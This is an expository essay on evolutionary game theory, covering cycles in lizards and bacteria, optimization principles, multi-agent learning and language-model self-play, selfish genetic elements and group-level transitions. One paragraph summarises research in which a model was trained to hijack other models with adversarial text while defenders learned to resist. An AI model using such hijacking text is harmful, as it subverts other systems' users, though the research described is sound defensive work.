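Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If 60% of a population play rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, then paper averages 0.4, rock 0 and scissors −0.4. Paper spreads, which eventually helps scissors, and the spread of scissors then helps rock. The population's average payoff is always zero, because every win is another player's loss.

In rock-paper-scissors under the continuous-time replicator equation, the product of the three strategies' population shares stays constant, so the population circles the even mixture without getting closer to it. The even mixture is a Nash equilibrium but not an evolutionarily stable strategy. A rare rock-player gets zero against the mixture, just as the mixture does against itself, and the mixture does no better against rock than rock does against itself.

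Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively found a natural version in side-blotched lizards and described it in a 1996 *Nature* paper, which Hilbe (2025) reproduces in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*. Males have one of three throat colors. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories, blue males hold smaller ones, and yellow males hold none but look like females and sneak matings. Sinervo and Lively studied the lizards on a 250-meter sandstone outcrop in California from 1990 to 1995, and from 1991 on they mapped the home ranges of 62 to 127 males a year. They estimated each male's fitness from the number of females living on his range, counting a female as a fraction if her range also overlapped with other males' ranges.

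Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993–94 and blue again in 1995. The effects of neighbors fit this order. In 1992, each orange neighbor reduced the number of females to which a blue male had exclusive access by 0.11 on average, but increased it by 0.23 for a yellow male. Blue males gained a share of 0.25 females for each yellow neighbor.

A single turn is weak evidence of a cycle, but later data support it. Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, analyzed counts from the original population up to 2013 and from three new populations that the researchers had started in 1999 with different mixtures of colors. Their estimates confirmed that orange does best against blue, yellow against orange and blue against yellow, with oscillations lasting four to five years.

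They also found that each color does worst among lizards of the same color, which pulls the population toward a stable mixture. The population may therefore have an equilibrium after all, with chance and the weather repeatedly pushing it away.

Friedman and colleagues assumed three inherited variants, one for each color. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two, for orange and blue. Yellow males seem to develop from the same genetic background as blue ones. This casts doubt on the exact payoffs that Friedman and colleagues estimated, but not on the observation that each color became common in turn. In simulations by Corl and colleagues, the game preserved the colors better when there were two variants and the same background could produce blue or yellow males than when there were three variants.

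Three strains of *E. coli* form a cycle with a simpler mechanism. *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors*, by Kerr, Riley and colleagues, describes a strain that makes a toxin, a strain that the toxin kills, and a resistant strain. The resistant bacteria outgrow the toxin-makers because they don't carry the toxin genes, which slow growth. The sensitive bacteria outgrow the resistant ones, whose resistance interferes with taking up nutrients. According to the review *Spatial structure*, all three can persist on a surface, where the strains keep displacing one another from patches. In a well-mixed liquid, toxin-makers rarely thrive when they are scarce, because other bacteria also benefit when the toxin kills.

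### Selection toward extinction

Selection can eliminate a whole population. Suppose animals breed once and die, leaving 1.5 offspring each if none of them is selfish. A selfish animal leaves 0.2 more offspring than the others, but if a share p of the population is selfish, every animal leaves 0.8p fewer. Selfish animals have the same advantage however common they are, so they take over. Each animal then leaves only 0.9 offspring, and the population shrinks by 10% every generation.

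Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. It happens only if the harm doesn't ease as numbers fall. If the selfish animals did their damage by eating too much, for example, a smaller population would have more food per head, and the decline might stop.

### When evolution optimizes anything at all

Selection doesn't maximize mean fitness in these examples, but it might still maximize another quantity. In *When does evolution optimize?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) worked out exactly when such a quantity exists.

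A type's fitness can be written as ρ(X, E), where X is its strategy and E is its environment, including the other members of its population. This is invasion fitness expressed as a growth rate, so a rare type spreads if ρ is positive and disappears if it is negative. An optimization principle is a function of the strategy alone whose maximum is where evolution will end up, whichever strategies are available. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain that it has to work for every set of available strategies because otherwise we could find the evolutionarily stable strategy first and then make up a function that peaks there.

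Metz and colleagues prove that an optimization principle exists if and only if there are functions ψ and φ such that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)]

This means one number for the strategy and one for the environment must be enough to tell whether a type will grow or shrink.

Microbes that compete for a single food satisfy the condition. For example, three types might need at least 5, 4 and 3 units of food in their surroundings to maintain their numbers. Here φ is the amount of food, and ψ is minus the amount a type needs. The first type grows until it has eaten the food down to 5 units. The second can still grow at that level, so it invades and eats the food down to 4, where the first starves. The third then invades and eats the food down to 3, where the second starves. Evolution has maximized ψ, which measures how well a type can live on little food.

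The same reasoning works in general. A settled population neither grows nor shrinks, so its ψ and the environment's φ add to zero, and a mutant can invade only if its ψ is higher. Each successful invasion therefore lowers φ. Gyllenberg and colleagues call φ a "pessimisation principle" because evolution ends with the worst attainable environment and the type that can only just survive in it.

The hawk–dove game fails the condition. A rare hawk can invade a population of doves, and a rare dove can invade a population of hawks, so each would need a higher ψ than the other. Rock-paper-scissors fails too, because ψ would have to rise from rock to paper, from paper to scissors, and from scissors back to rock. Gyllenberg and colleagues show that a single such cycle rules out an optimization principle. They also show that, under mild technical assumptions, the only obstacles are cycles (including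 some with ties), pairs of types that can each invade the other, and pairs that can each keep the other out.

Satisfying the condition doesn't mean organisms end up well off. In the prisoner's dilemma with random pairing, defectors can always invade cooperators and cooperators can never invade defectors, so ψ exists and is higher for defection.

The condition is stricter for familiar measures such as r, a type's rate of increase. Selection maximizes r only if changing the environment never changes which of two types has the higher r. This would be true if crowding raised every type's death rate by the same amount, but not if it killed small animals more often than large ones.

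Gyllenberg and colleagues think optimization principles are rare in nature, and suspect that they appear so often in models because theorists like simple mathematics. They also explain why predictions based on optimization often succeed anyway. An evolutionarily stable strategy has the highest fitness available in the environment it creates, so a biologist who measures the current environment can predict the strategy by looking for the best one there. But this method can't predict how fish will evolve under a new fishing policy, because the environment will change as the fish evolve.

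### Several learners at once

When engineers train one model on fixed data, each small gradient step lowers a single loss function. When two models train against each other, each one's loss also depends on the other's parameters, so it changes as the other learns. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues point out in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) that there is then no reason to expect the models' combined steps to lower any single function.

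In the simplest case, one player controls a number x and wants xy to be small, while the other controls y and wants xy to be large. If both follow their gradients continuously,

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x

Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the players move in a circle centered on the Nash equilibrium, x = y = 0. They can't be descending a single function, because its value would keep falling and they could never return to their starting point. If they take separate steps instead of moving continuously, they spiral outward. After 100 steps of size 0.1, they are about 64% farther from the equilibrium than when they began.

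Balduzzi and colleagues split the dynamics of any such game into two parts. One behaves like descent on a single function, and the other circles like the players above. Most games contain both. Players can be opposed without circling, as when one controls x and wants x² + y² to be small, while the other controls y and wants it to be large. Their combined steps descend a single function, x² − y², which is neither player's loss.

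Separating the parts makes it possible to correct for the circling. In the xy game, the correction adds a pull straight toward the equilibrium. The method was also tested on a small generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. Ordinary gradient steps failed completely, while the corrected ones converged quickly. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) develops the method further.

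It can be hard to tell whether training is going well. Balduzzi and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to measure progress without a single objective.

### Language models in self-play

Recent work on language models has the same problem. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to play against themselves at tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One set of parameters controls both players, and any reward for one role is an equal loss for the other. They warn that these opposed objectives can make training unstable. They therefore keep a separate running average of the rewards for each role in each game, and judge each result against that average. Without these averages, the models stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 training steps.

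Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, extend the approach to 29 families of games. They explain that the average reward over both roles is always zero, as in rock-paper-scissors, so it can't serve as the training objective. Instead, they calculate an update for each role while treating the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, then add the two updates, and the sum need not follow the gradient of any single function.

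Neither method changes that. Averages like those in SPIRAL make the updates less noisy but, as Li and colleagues note, don't change their expected direction. Both teams measure progress outside the games. In *GameSmith*, a small model's average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after it learned from a larger model's games, and to 64.9 after self-play. Self-play can therefore be useful even if the model isn't maximizing anything in the games.

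A model that trains only against its latest self may also cycle through the same strategies, forgetting how to beat earlier versions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a common remedy, fictitious self-play, in which the model trains against a mixture of all its past versions. Many of those are too weak for the model to learn much from, so one refinement is to choose opponents according to how likely the model is to beat them.

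OpenAI tested for this kind of forgetting. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack other models with text designed to hijack them, while training the defenders to resist and finish their original tasks. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and then dipped as the defender adapted. That pattern could mean that both sides were improving or that they were cycling through the same strategies, so the team tested saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better against every version, which suggests real improvement, at least on the one type of task tested.

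In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues switched to a varied population of defenders.

A defender's success rate is weak evidence of progress by itself, because a high rate could reflect a strong defender or a weak attacker. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the defender's win rate settled near 100%. The model's scores on separate safety tests also improved, which suggests that the defender did get stronger.

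Cycles can also arise without an opponent, from the preferences a model learns to satisfy. Suppose one person ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Developers often train models by scoring each reply based on people's preferences, but no set of scores can reproduce this cycle, for the same reason that no ψ exists for rock-paper-scissors.

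Some researchers therefore treat training as a game between two models whose replies people compare. Instead of the highest score, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a model that no alternative beats more than half the time. In this example, that model would give each reply a third of the time. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) proves that one update rule converges if there is an equilibrium that uses every available reply. The rule resembles the discrete replicator rule, but also uses the latest change in payoffs to predict the next one, which counteracts the tendency to spiral outward.

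Reaching an equilibrium may still take a long time if the model rarely tries unfamiliar replies. Nan, Li and colleagues show in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) that standard methods can become exponentially less efficient at learning as developers relax the penalty for departing from the original model. Their method explores deliberately and avoids this exponential loss of efficiency.

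## Genes as agents and conflict inside the genome

Genes inside one animal can gain at one another's expense, just as separate animals like hawks and doves can. Biologists often describe such cases by treating a gene, instead of the organism, as an agent trying to leave copies of itself. This "gene's-eye view" goes back to George Williams's 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. In 1972 Hamilton imagined an intelligent gene working out which behavior of its carrier would put the most copies of it into later generations. Richard Dawkins built *The Selfish Gene* (1976) around the idea.

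### Replicators and vehicles

Dawkins called genes replicators and bodies vehicles. A replicator is something that gives rise to copies of itself. *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology* lists copying fidelity, fecundity and longevity as the properties that let genes form long lineages of identical copies. *Vehicles, Replicators, and Intercellular Movement of Genetic Information* uses Dawkins's definition of a vehicle as a unit that "houses a collection of replicators" and works to preserve and spread them.

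Sexual organisms reproduce, but they don't copy themselves. A chick gets half of each parent's alleles, so each parent's own combination of alleles disappears when it dies. Selection can't make that combination steadily more common over a thousand generations, but it can do this for an allele, because copies of the allele may last that long. Dawkins concluded that genes are the ultimate beneficiaries of selection.

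Biologists use this view in two ways, one of which is bookkeeping. An allele for longer spines spreads because cactuses with long spines leave more offspring, and we can record this as the success of either the allele or the cactus. Gardner notes in *The strategic revolution* that Dawkins expected both descriptions always to give the same predictions. Gardner argues that if they do, neither can be more correct than the other.

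The other use is a claim that particular genes spread despite being useless or harmful to the organism. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines these as stretches of DNA that enhance their own transmission at the expense of other genes in the genome. We couldn't predict their spread by asking what is good for the organism. According to *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026), biologists once considered them oddities but now find them across the tree of life. The bookkeeping isn't evidence that they exist, since it would work equally well if every gene helped its carrier.

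### Meiotic drive

Each of an animal's two alleles of a gene normally enters half of its eggs or sperm, but a meiotic driver enters more than half. In fruit flies, for example, a group of linked genes called Segregation Distorter kills sperm that carry a rival version of the chromosome. Losing these sperm also makes the male less fertile, as Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*.

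An invented driver shows how such a gene can spread. Suppose it enters 80% of the gametes of an animal with one copy, and that animals with one or two copies leave 20% fewer offspring. While the driver is rare, almost every carrier has one copy. An ordinary allele enters half the gametes of an animal with normal fertility, so the driver's success relative to an ordinary allele is

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 1) = 1.28

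The driver therefore becomes 28% more common each generation, despite the harm it does. If it starts at 1% of the alleles at its locus, it reaches about half after 16 generations and more than 99% after 23. By then there are almost no other alleles left to exclude from the gametes, so driving no longer gives it an advantage, but every animal still has 20% fewer offspring.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, give the general condition. If c is the fraction of offspring that carriers lose and the driver enters a share (1 + t)/2 of the gametes, it spreads when

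c < t(1 − c)

In the example t is 0.6, so the condition is 0.2 < 0.48.

### Genes that depend on one parent

Mitochondrial genes that cause male sterility in plants can spread even when meiosis is fair. Suppose a normal plant makes 10 seeds and fathers 10 more on other plants, while a plant that makes no pollen uses the resources it saves to make 12 seeds instead of 10. A mitochondrial gene is passed to all the seeds a plant makes and none that it fathers, so losing the pollen raises its copies from 10 to 12. An allele in the nucleus is passed to half of both kinds of seed, so its copies fall from 10 to 6.

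A gene's effect on its own spread can also depend on which parent supplied it. In mammals and seed plants, a few hundred genes are "imprinted", meaning the copy from one parent is more active than the copy from the other, which is often silent. According to David Haig's kinship theory, imprinting evolved because the two copies have different chances of being present in the individual's relatives.

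Suppose a fetus can draw extra nutrients from its mother, which gives it 0.2 more offspring in its lifetime but leaves the mother's later young with 0.6 fewer offspring in total. Each later sibling has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene copy that the fetus got from its mother. If the later young have a different, unrelated father, they have no chance of inheriting the copy that the fetus got from its father. The net effect of taking the nutrients is therefore 0.2 − (0.5 × 0.6), or −0.1, for the maternal copy and 0.2 for the paternal copy.

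Selection will then favor a growth-promoting gene that is active when it comes from the father and silent when it comes from the mother. Haig used a game-theoretic model to show that this pattern is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Ågren and Patten report in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (2022) that the evidence mostly fits his theory.

### Greenbeard genes and the fire ant

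A greenbeard gene gives its carriers a recognizable mark, lets them detect it in others, and makes them treat those others differently. Hamilton proposed the idea, and Dawkins used a green beard as the example of the mark. According to *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta*, Hamilton suspected that one gene couldn't do all this and that "something like a supergene" might be needed.

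The best-known example comes from the red fire ant and a gene called *Gp-9*, with variants B and b. *Unexpected patterns of segregation distortion at a selfish supergene* explains that in the invasive United States population, colonies with a single queen contain only B, while in colonies with several queens, every egg-laying queen carries b. Workers with one copy of each variant kill young queens with two copies of B, which they probably recognize by smell. Queens with two copies of b don't survive to reproduce, so the remaining queens have one copy of each.

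Wilson first describes this as the b variant pursuing the goal of eliminating its competitor, then asks why the agent needs to be a gene, since it is the whole ant that detects and kills a queen. He argues that we should switch from the organism to the gene only when we have to.

When a worker kills a BB queen and spares a Bb queen, b benefits. Most of the worker's other genes don't, because the dead queen was about as likely to carry copies of them as the one that survived. The killing also removes good queens. Zeng, Eidson and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental bias of body size and caste by the fire ant social supergene*, note that BB queens are heavier, have more fat and are better at founding colonies without workers. So treating the worker as the agent is a reasonable way to describe how the killing happens, but it doesn't explain why the behavior spread.

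Zeng and colleagues describe b as a supergene of more than 500 genes, so "gene" isn't quite the right word for the agent either. Three inversions (stretches of chromosome that have flipped around) help hold these genes together, so ants inherit them as a block. *Gp-9* is only a marker for the supergene, and Hamilton's suspicion was correct.

The supergene has another advantage besides killing rivals. Carriers of b are already over-represented among young queens at the pupal stage, before workers start to kill any. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the proportion of Bb among worker pupae rose from about 50% in the lightest quarter to about 70% in the heaviest. The supergene therefore seems to make larvae more likely to develop into larger ants, including queens.

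### The parliament of genes

If such genes are widespread, the success of predictions based on individual fitness is puzzling. The biologist Egbert Leigh offered an explanation in 1971. A gene that spreads by harming the organism also harms most of the organism's other genes, so a mutation in any of them that suppresses the harmful gene will tend to spread. Because these other genes far outnumber the harmful one, they should usually manage to suppress it. Leigh called them the parliament of genes.

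Scott and West modeled genes that gain by distorting a trait, such as drivers on the X chromosome that kill Y-carrying sperm, so that males father mostly daughters. To illustrate their result, suppose the driver in the earlier calculation has taken over, so every animal has a fitness of 0.8. A mutation at another locus silences the driver, but silencing it reduces offspring by 5%. Animals with this suppressor have a fitness of 0.95, so while the suppressor is rare it becomes about 19% more common each generation. Once most animals have the suppressor, the driver enters only half of its carriers' gametes, and its carriers still have 5% fewer offspring, so the driver disappears. In general, a suppressor spreads whenever it reduces fitness less than the distortion it prevents would.

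This suppressor would not spread against a driver that lowered its carriers' fitness by only 3%. But Scott and West find that selection tends to make weak drivers stronger. If the weak driver entered 55% of gametes, for example, a mutant version that entered 80% and lowered fitness by 20% would replace it, and the suppressor would then spread.

New distorters keep arising, so Scott and West also calculated the average distortion over long periods. Leigh called the genes that gain from a distortion a "cabal". If they make up a share θ of the genome, and each gene is as likely to produce a new distorter as a new suppressor, then

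average distortion ≈ kθ / (1 − θ)

where k is the distortion that an unsuppressed gene causes. The size of the genome and the mutation rate don't matter, because increasing either speeds up the arrival of distorters and suppressors equally. Scott and West estimate that about 4% of a woman's genes would gain from a surplus of daughters. With θ at 0.04, the average distortion is about 4% of k.

Evidence from fruit flies supports the model. Crosses between species can produce very uneven sex ratios, because the offspring inherit distorters without the suppressors that had masked their effects. Suppressors are also known in most species that have X-chromosome drivers. Segregation Distorter falls outside the model, since it gains by killing rival sperm rather than by changing a trait of the organism. But Chang and colleagues surveyed 90 fly strains and found that its suppressors are widespread,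 so Leigh's reasoning seems to apply there too.

The parliament of genes doesn't always suppress selfish genes, however. Scott and West assume that suppression reduces fitness only slightly, and claim only that serious distortion will be unusual. *Ancient gene drives* describes drivers that have apparently persisted at stable frequencies, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of years.

### A formal version of the selfish gene

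In *A formal theory of the selfish gene*, Gardner and Welch (2011) apply Grafen's method to genes. Their agent is a physical piece of DNA at one position in one cell. Its options are the effects it alone controls, and its fitness is the number of positions in the next generation that receive a copy of it. Grafen had to assume fair meiosis, but Gardner and Welch don't need to, because the extra gametes a meiotic driver gets into count toward its own fitness.

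Gardner and Welch prove links like Grafen's between selection on genes and an optimization program. When genes affect one another's success, the quantity maximized is the gene's inclusive fitness, which includes its effects on other genes, weighted by relatedness. A gene can therefore be altruistic, for example by giving up copies of itself to help related genes in another body. Gardner and Welch conclude that the theory of the selfish gene is misnamed.

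Gardner and Welch also disagree with Dawkins about what the agent is. Dawkins meant the allele, including all its copies in every body. Gardner and Welch mean the individual piece of DNA, and they regard an allele as a strategy it might follow. Imprinting supports their view, because the maternal and paternal copies in a fetus can be the same allele and still gain from different behavior. Gardner suggests that thinking about alleles may have kept Dawkins from noticing this conflict.

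But Dawkins's main argument for genes doesn't apply to this choice of agent, since a piece of DNA in a bird's wing lasts no longer than the bird. Gardner accepts this because he never found the argument persuasive. He says that adaptations exist in the present and that we find them packaged into organisms.

The formal theory has the same weakness as Grafen's, because its links would hold even if genes were badly adapted. It also applies most naturally to simple effects, such as the structure of a protein. Many genes contribute to an eye and none controls it alone, so we would have to divide it into a large number of separate gene-level adaptations.

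### Criticisms and replies

Okasha accepts genes as agents in cases like meiotic drive. Wilson points out that genes meet only one of Okasha's three grounds for describing something as an agent, because they have adaptations but show neither goal-directed nor flexible behavior. Genes pass the test of unity of purpose, but only because we have credited them with the single purpose of leaving copies of themselves. Gardner and Welch defend the analogy between genes and agents by its usefulness in research, as Gardner does for organisms. By that standard, Haig's work on imprinting strongly supports the analogy.

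Critics also object that a gene's effect depends on the other genes around it, so selection may favor it in one body and oppose it in another. Gardner and Welch respond by leaving these interactions out of a gene's inclusive fitness and counting only its additive effects. They add that the same restriction applies when we treat organisms as agents. This is a fair reply, but they acknowledge that ignoring the interactions can give a quite inaccurate account of how a population evolves. As with Fisher's theorem, we learn which alleles selection currently favors but not where the population will end up.

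The third criticism concerns the language itself. In 2006 the population geneticist Brian Charlesworth praised Austin Burt and Robert Trivers's book *Genes in Conflict* but complained that genes "do not 'want' anything". Lucy Sullivan had earlier attacked an "Oxford school of biological science fiction" for its murderous mitochondria and surrendering organelles. Ågren and Patten, who recount this history, think Sullivan misunderstood much of the science but was right that such language can distract from the biology. Such language also encourages the Darwinian paranoia that Godfrey-Smith warned about.

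Their remedy is "licensed anthropomorphizing", a term they take from Grafen. A biologist may ask what she would do if she were a gene on the X chromosome, provided she then builds a mathematical model to check the answer.

The X chromosome shows why the check is needed. It spends two-thirds of its time in females, so treating it as an agent suggests that it should evolve to benefit females at males' expense. In 2019 Patten modeled the genotypes directly and found that alleles benefiting males spread more easily. This result assumed that a male's single copy has as much effect as a female's two. Without that assumption, alleles benefiting females could have the advantage. Treating the chromosome as an agent correctly identified the direction in which selection pushes, but the outcome also depended on how the genes work.

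A model can show that an explanation is coherent without showing that it is true. For example, *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* (2025) models genes that gain bargaining power by putting the whole organism at risk, and suggests that this might help explain why so many early mammalian embryos die. Testing that suggestion would require evidence from embryos. Ågren and Patten themselves give an example of a plausible argument that seems to fail. Chloroplasts, like mitochondria, usually come from only one parent, so they should conflict with the nucleus as often as mitochondria do, yet biologists have found hardly any cases.

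## How groups become single organisms

The parliament of genes helps explain how an organism stays united, but not how it came to exist. An animal's body is a group of cells whose distant ancestors lived on their own. In their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described several events after which things that used to reproduce independently could reproduce only as parts of something larger. Separate genes joined in chromosomes, single cells gave rise to multicellular bodies, and solitary insects gave rise to colonies. Biologists call these events evolutionary transitions in individuality, because each produced a new kind of individual that selection could act on.

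Some transitions start with relatives that stay together, like the cells of a body, while others join unrelated partners. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* gives the example of aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria. Mitochondria are another example, since they descend from bacteria that began living inside another microbe.

### The steps of a transition

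A transition begins when a group forms, for instance because newly divided cells fail to separate. The group can evolve much further only if its members gain more by helping it than by exploiting it. Members may then divide the labor. In the green alga *Volvox carteri*, about 2,000 small cells swim and never divide again, while about 16 large ones produce the next generation. Finally, members lose the ability to reproduce alone. A swimming cell leaves no descendants, so its genes can spread only through the reproductive cells it helps to carry.

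The steps can overlap, and conflict can appear late. According to *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, multicellular life began without conflict because the first small clusters of cells were clones, and conflict arose later. Insect colonies had conflict from the start.

Most animals begin life as a single cell, and this bottleneck keeps conflict among their cells low. Suppose a tenth of the cells in a simple body carry a mutation that makes them divide faster but harms the body. If each offspring grew from ten random cells, about 65% of offspring would start with at least one mutant, which could then spread within the body. If each offspring grows from one cell, only 10% inherit the mutation. Every cell in those bodies has it, so the mutants have no cooperative cells to exploit, and selection among bodies removes them. In the other bodies, the cells are genetically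 identical, so a cell loses nothing by helping its sisters reproduce instead of reproducing itself.

Honeybee workers aren't clones. A queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4, but to a half-sister's sons it is only 1/8, so selection favors workers that eat one another's eggs. This behavior, called policing, leaves a worker with little to gain from laying. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) ranks such repression alongside kin selection as a major force in the evolution of cooperation. Individuals that can't outcompete their neighbors within the group can succeed only by making the group more productive.

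Fair meiosis suppresses competition among genes, so an allele can usually spread only by helping the organism. Competition among genes also had to be suppressed long before meiosis existed. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) models primitive cells that carried self-copying molecules, which may have begun as parasites. In the model, cells with these molecules could replace cells without them only if the copying was tied to cell division. This link partly suppressed selection for the molecules that copied themselves fastest.

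### Group benefit and group adaptation

A trait can be good for a group without having evolved for that reason. In 1966 George Williams contrasted a herd of fleet deer with a fleet herd of deer. If each deer runs fast to save itself, the herd is fast too, but only as a by-product.

The Price equation can separate selection between groups from selection within them. If groups are the same size and offspring inherit the trait exactly,

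change in average trait = Cov(wᵢ, sᵢ) + E[Cov(wᵢⱼ, sᵢⱼ)]

where wᵢ and sᵢ are the average relative fitness and trait value in group i, and wᵢⱼ and sᵢⱼ are those of its member j. The first term compares groups, and the other is the average covariance inside a group.

Suppose there are two groups of ten animals. Each animal leaves 1 offspring plus 5 times the fraction of helpers in its group, and each helper leaves 1 fewer.

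| | Helpers at first | Offspring per helper | Offspring per non-helper | Helpers among offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 4 | 5 | 76% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 1 | 2 | 11% |
| Both together | 50% | 3.4 | 2.6 | 57% |

Helpers become less common in each group but more common overall, because the first group leaves 42 offspring and the second leaves 18. Selection between groups adds 0.12 to the helpers' share, and selection within groups subtracts about 0.053.

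Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), argue that this isn't enough to make a group an agent. They divide Grafen's links between selection and optimization into six and apply them to groups, treating the group as an agent that maximizes its expected reproductive success. If the members are clones, all six links hold. If the members differ genetically but there is no competition between them, four hold. A population of equally poor groups may then fail to improve, because a rare mutant shares its group with non-mutants, and a better group might require several members to change at once. When members do compete, none of the links holds in general. In the example, a group's reproductive success is highest when every member helps and leaves 5 offspring, but a lone non-helper in such a group would leave 5.5.

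Gardner and Grafen conclude that policing isn't a group adaptation either, because it evolves while members are still competing and the group doesn't yet qualify as an agent.

Their model treats all members as interchangeable, which leaves out the insect colonies that the term "superorganism" originally described. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) adds queens that do all the reproducing and workers that do none. All six links then hold whether queens, workers or both control what the colony does. When workers have some control, selection is guaranteed to respond to differences among colonies only if the workers are related to the queen. But the model doesn't include separate sexes or egg-laying workers, two common causes of conflict in real colonies, so it doesn't apply to honeybees, for example.

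Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who defend the importance of group selection, consider Gardner and Grafen's standard too strict. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, they define a group adaptation as a trait that evolved because of selection between groups, even if selection within groups opposed it. Helping in the example would qualify. Their position has some merit, since biologists credit organisms with adaptations even though some of an organism's genes compete with one another.

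Both sides would calculate the same change in the number of helpers, but they disagree about whether "adaptation" refers to a trait's history or the apparent design of the whole group. I think Sober and Wilson's definition is a reasonable account of why a trait exists, but it doesn't justify predicting a group's behavior by asking what would be best for the group, which here would have led us to predict wrongly that everyone helps.

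Even an insect colony can fail to act as one agent. Robert Wilson notes that Okasha's example is the stingless bee *Melipona*. Far more of its larvae develop into queens than the colony can use, and workers kill most of the extra queens.

### Muir's hens

Laying hens often share cages and may peck one another to death, so farmers commonly trim their beaks. In 1982 the animal breeder William Muir began an experiment with White Leghorn hens whose beaks he left intact. He housed each father's daughters together and selected whole cages for breeding based on how well each group survived and laid eggs.

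Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third. Over the experiment, average survival during the year rose from 169 days to 348, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, but living hens also laid more often, on 68% of days instead of 52%.

Breeding from the best individuals can have the opposite effect, because a hen may lay more eggs than her cagemates by bullying them. David Sloan Wilson has popularized an account of a line bred from the most productive hen in each cage. After six generations, only three of the nine hens in one cage were left. They had killed the other six and were almost featherless.

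In the published comparison, Muir and James Craig tested the group-selected hens against a commercial strain that breeders had selected for the output of individual hens. In crowded cages, the commercial hens injured and killed one another much more often. But the two strains had different ancestors, so the method of selection may not account for the whole difference.

Choosing the best cages also meant choosing the best families, because cagemates were sisters or half-sisters. This fits Gardner and Grafen's view that group selection and kin selection are two ways of describing the same process. The cages didn't become organisms, though, because Muir decided which cages reproduced and every hen could still have chicks of her own.

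### Snowflake yeast

Brewer's yeast normally lives as single cells. In an experiment published in 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues grew ten populations of it in shaken tubes. Once a day they let the yeast settle for 45 minutes, then moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to a fresh tube. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations.

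A snowflake forms when new cells stay attached to their mothers, and it reproduces when a branch breaks off. All the cells in a branch descend from the one at its base, so the clusters had a single-cell bottleneck from the beginning. More cells began to die in the larger clusters. Ratcliff's team interpreted this as a simple division of labor, because dead cells make weak points where branches can break away.

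The team has kept a version of the experiment running. In 2023 it reported that after 600 rounds of selection, yeast growing without oxygen formed clusters visible to the naked eye, about 20,000 times larger than at the start. The cells had grown longer and their branches had become entangled, so a cluster held together even when many of its links broke. Clusters that competed for scarce oxygen became only about six times larger.

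A 2025 report covered the first 1,000 days of the experiment. Yeast with four sets of chromosomes instead of two appeared within 50 days and persisted in ten populations, although yeast usually loses extra sets in laboratory experiments. The extra chromosomes made the cells larger, which made the clusters larger.

The snowflakes have therefore completed the early steps of a transition. They form groups that reproduce, and their bottleneck limits conflict. But they have little division of labor apart from the dying cells, and any living cell can still start a new cluster.

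### Selection imposed from outside

Ratcliff and Muir both set up selection on groups. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) argues that an environment can also impose this selection, a process it calls ecological scaffolding. Rainey imagines a pond where microbes can reach oxygen only by forming mats around reeds. Each mat grows from a single cell, and when a mat dies, a cell from another mat recolonizes its reed. The mats then have offspring that resemble them, even though the microbes have no inherited ability to form an organism.

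Rainey's laboratory imposed such a scaffold on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers put an equal mixture of the two strains in each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of these communities and started two new ones from each of the other 30, using about 100 cells for each new community. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both strains persisted.

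The balance lasted because the researchers kept choosing balanced communities. Rainey expects longer selection to favor bacteria that maintain the balance themselves. Mathematical models support this prediction, but this experiment didn't show it.

### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey thinks people and AI could undergo a similar transition. If a law required everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child, pairs of humans and devices would vary, reproduce and pass on their characteristics. Selection could favor pairs that worked well together, and each partner might come to depend on the other until the law was no longer needed.

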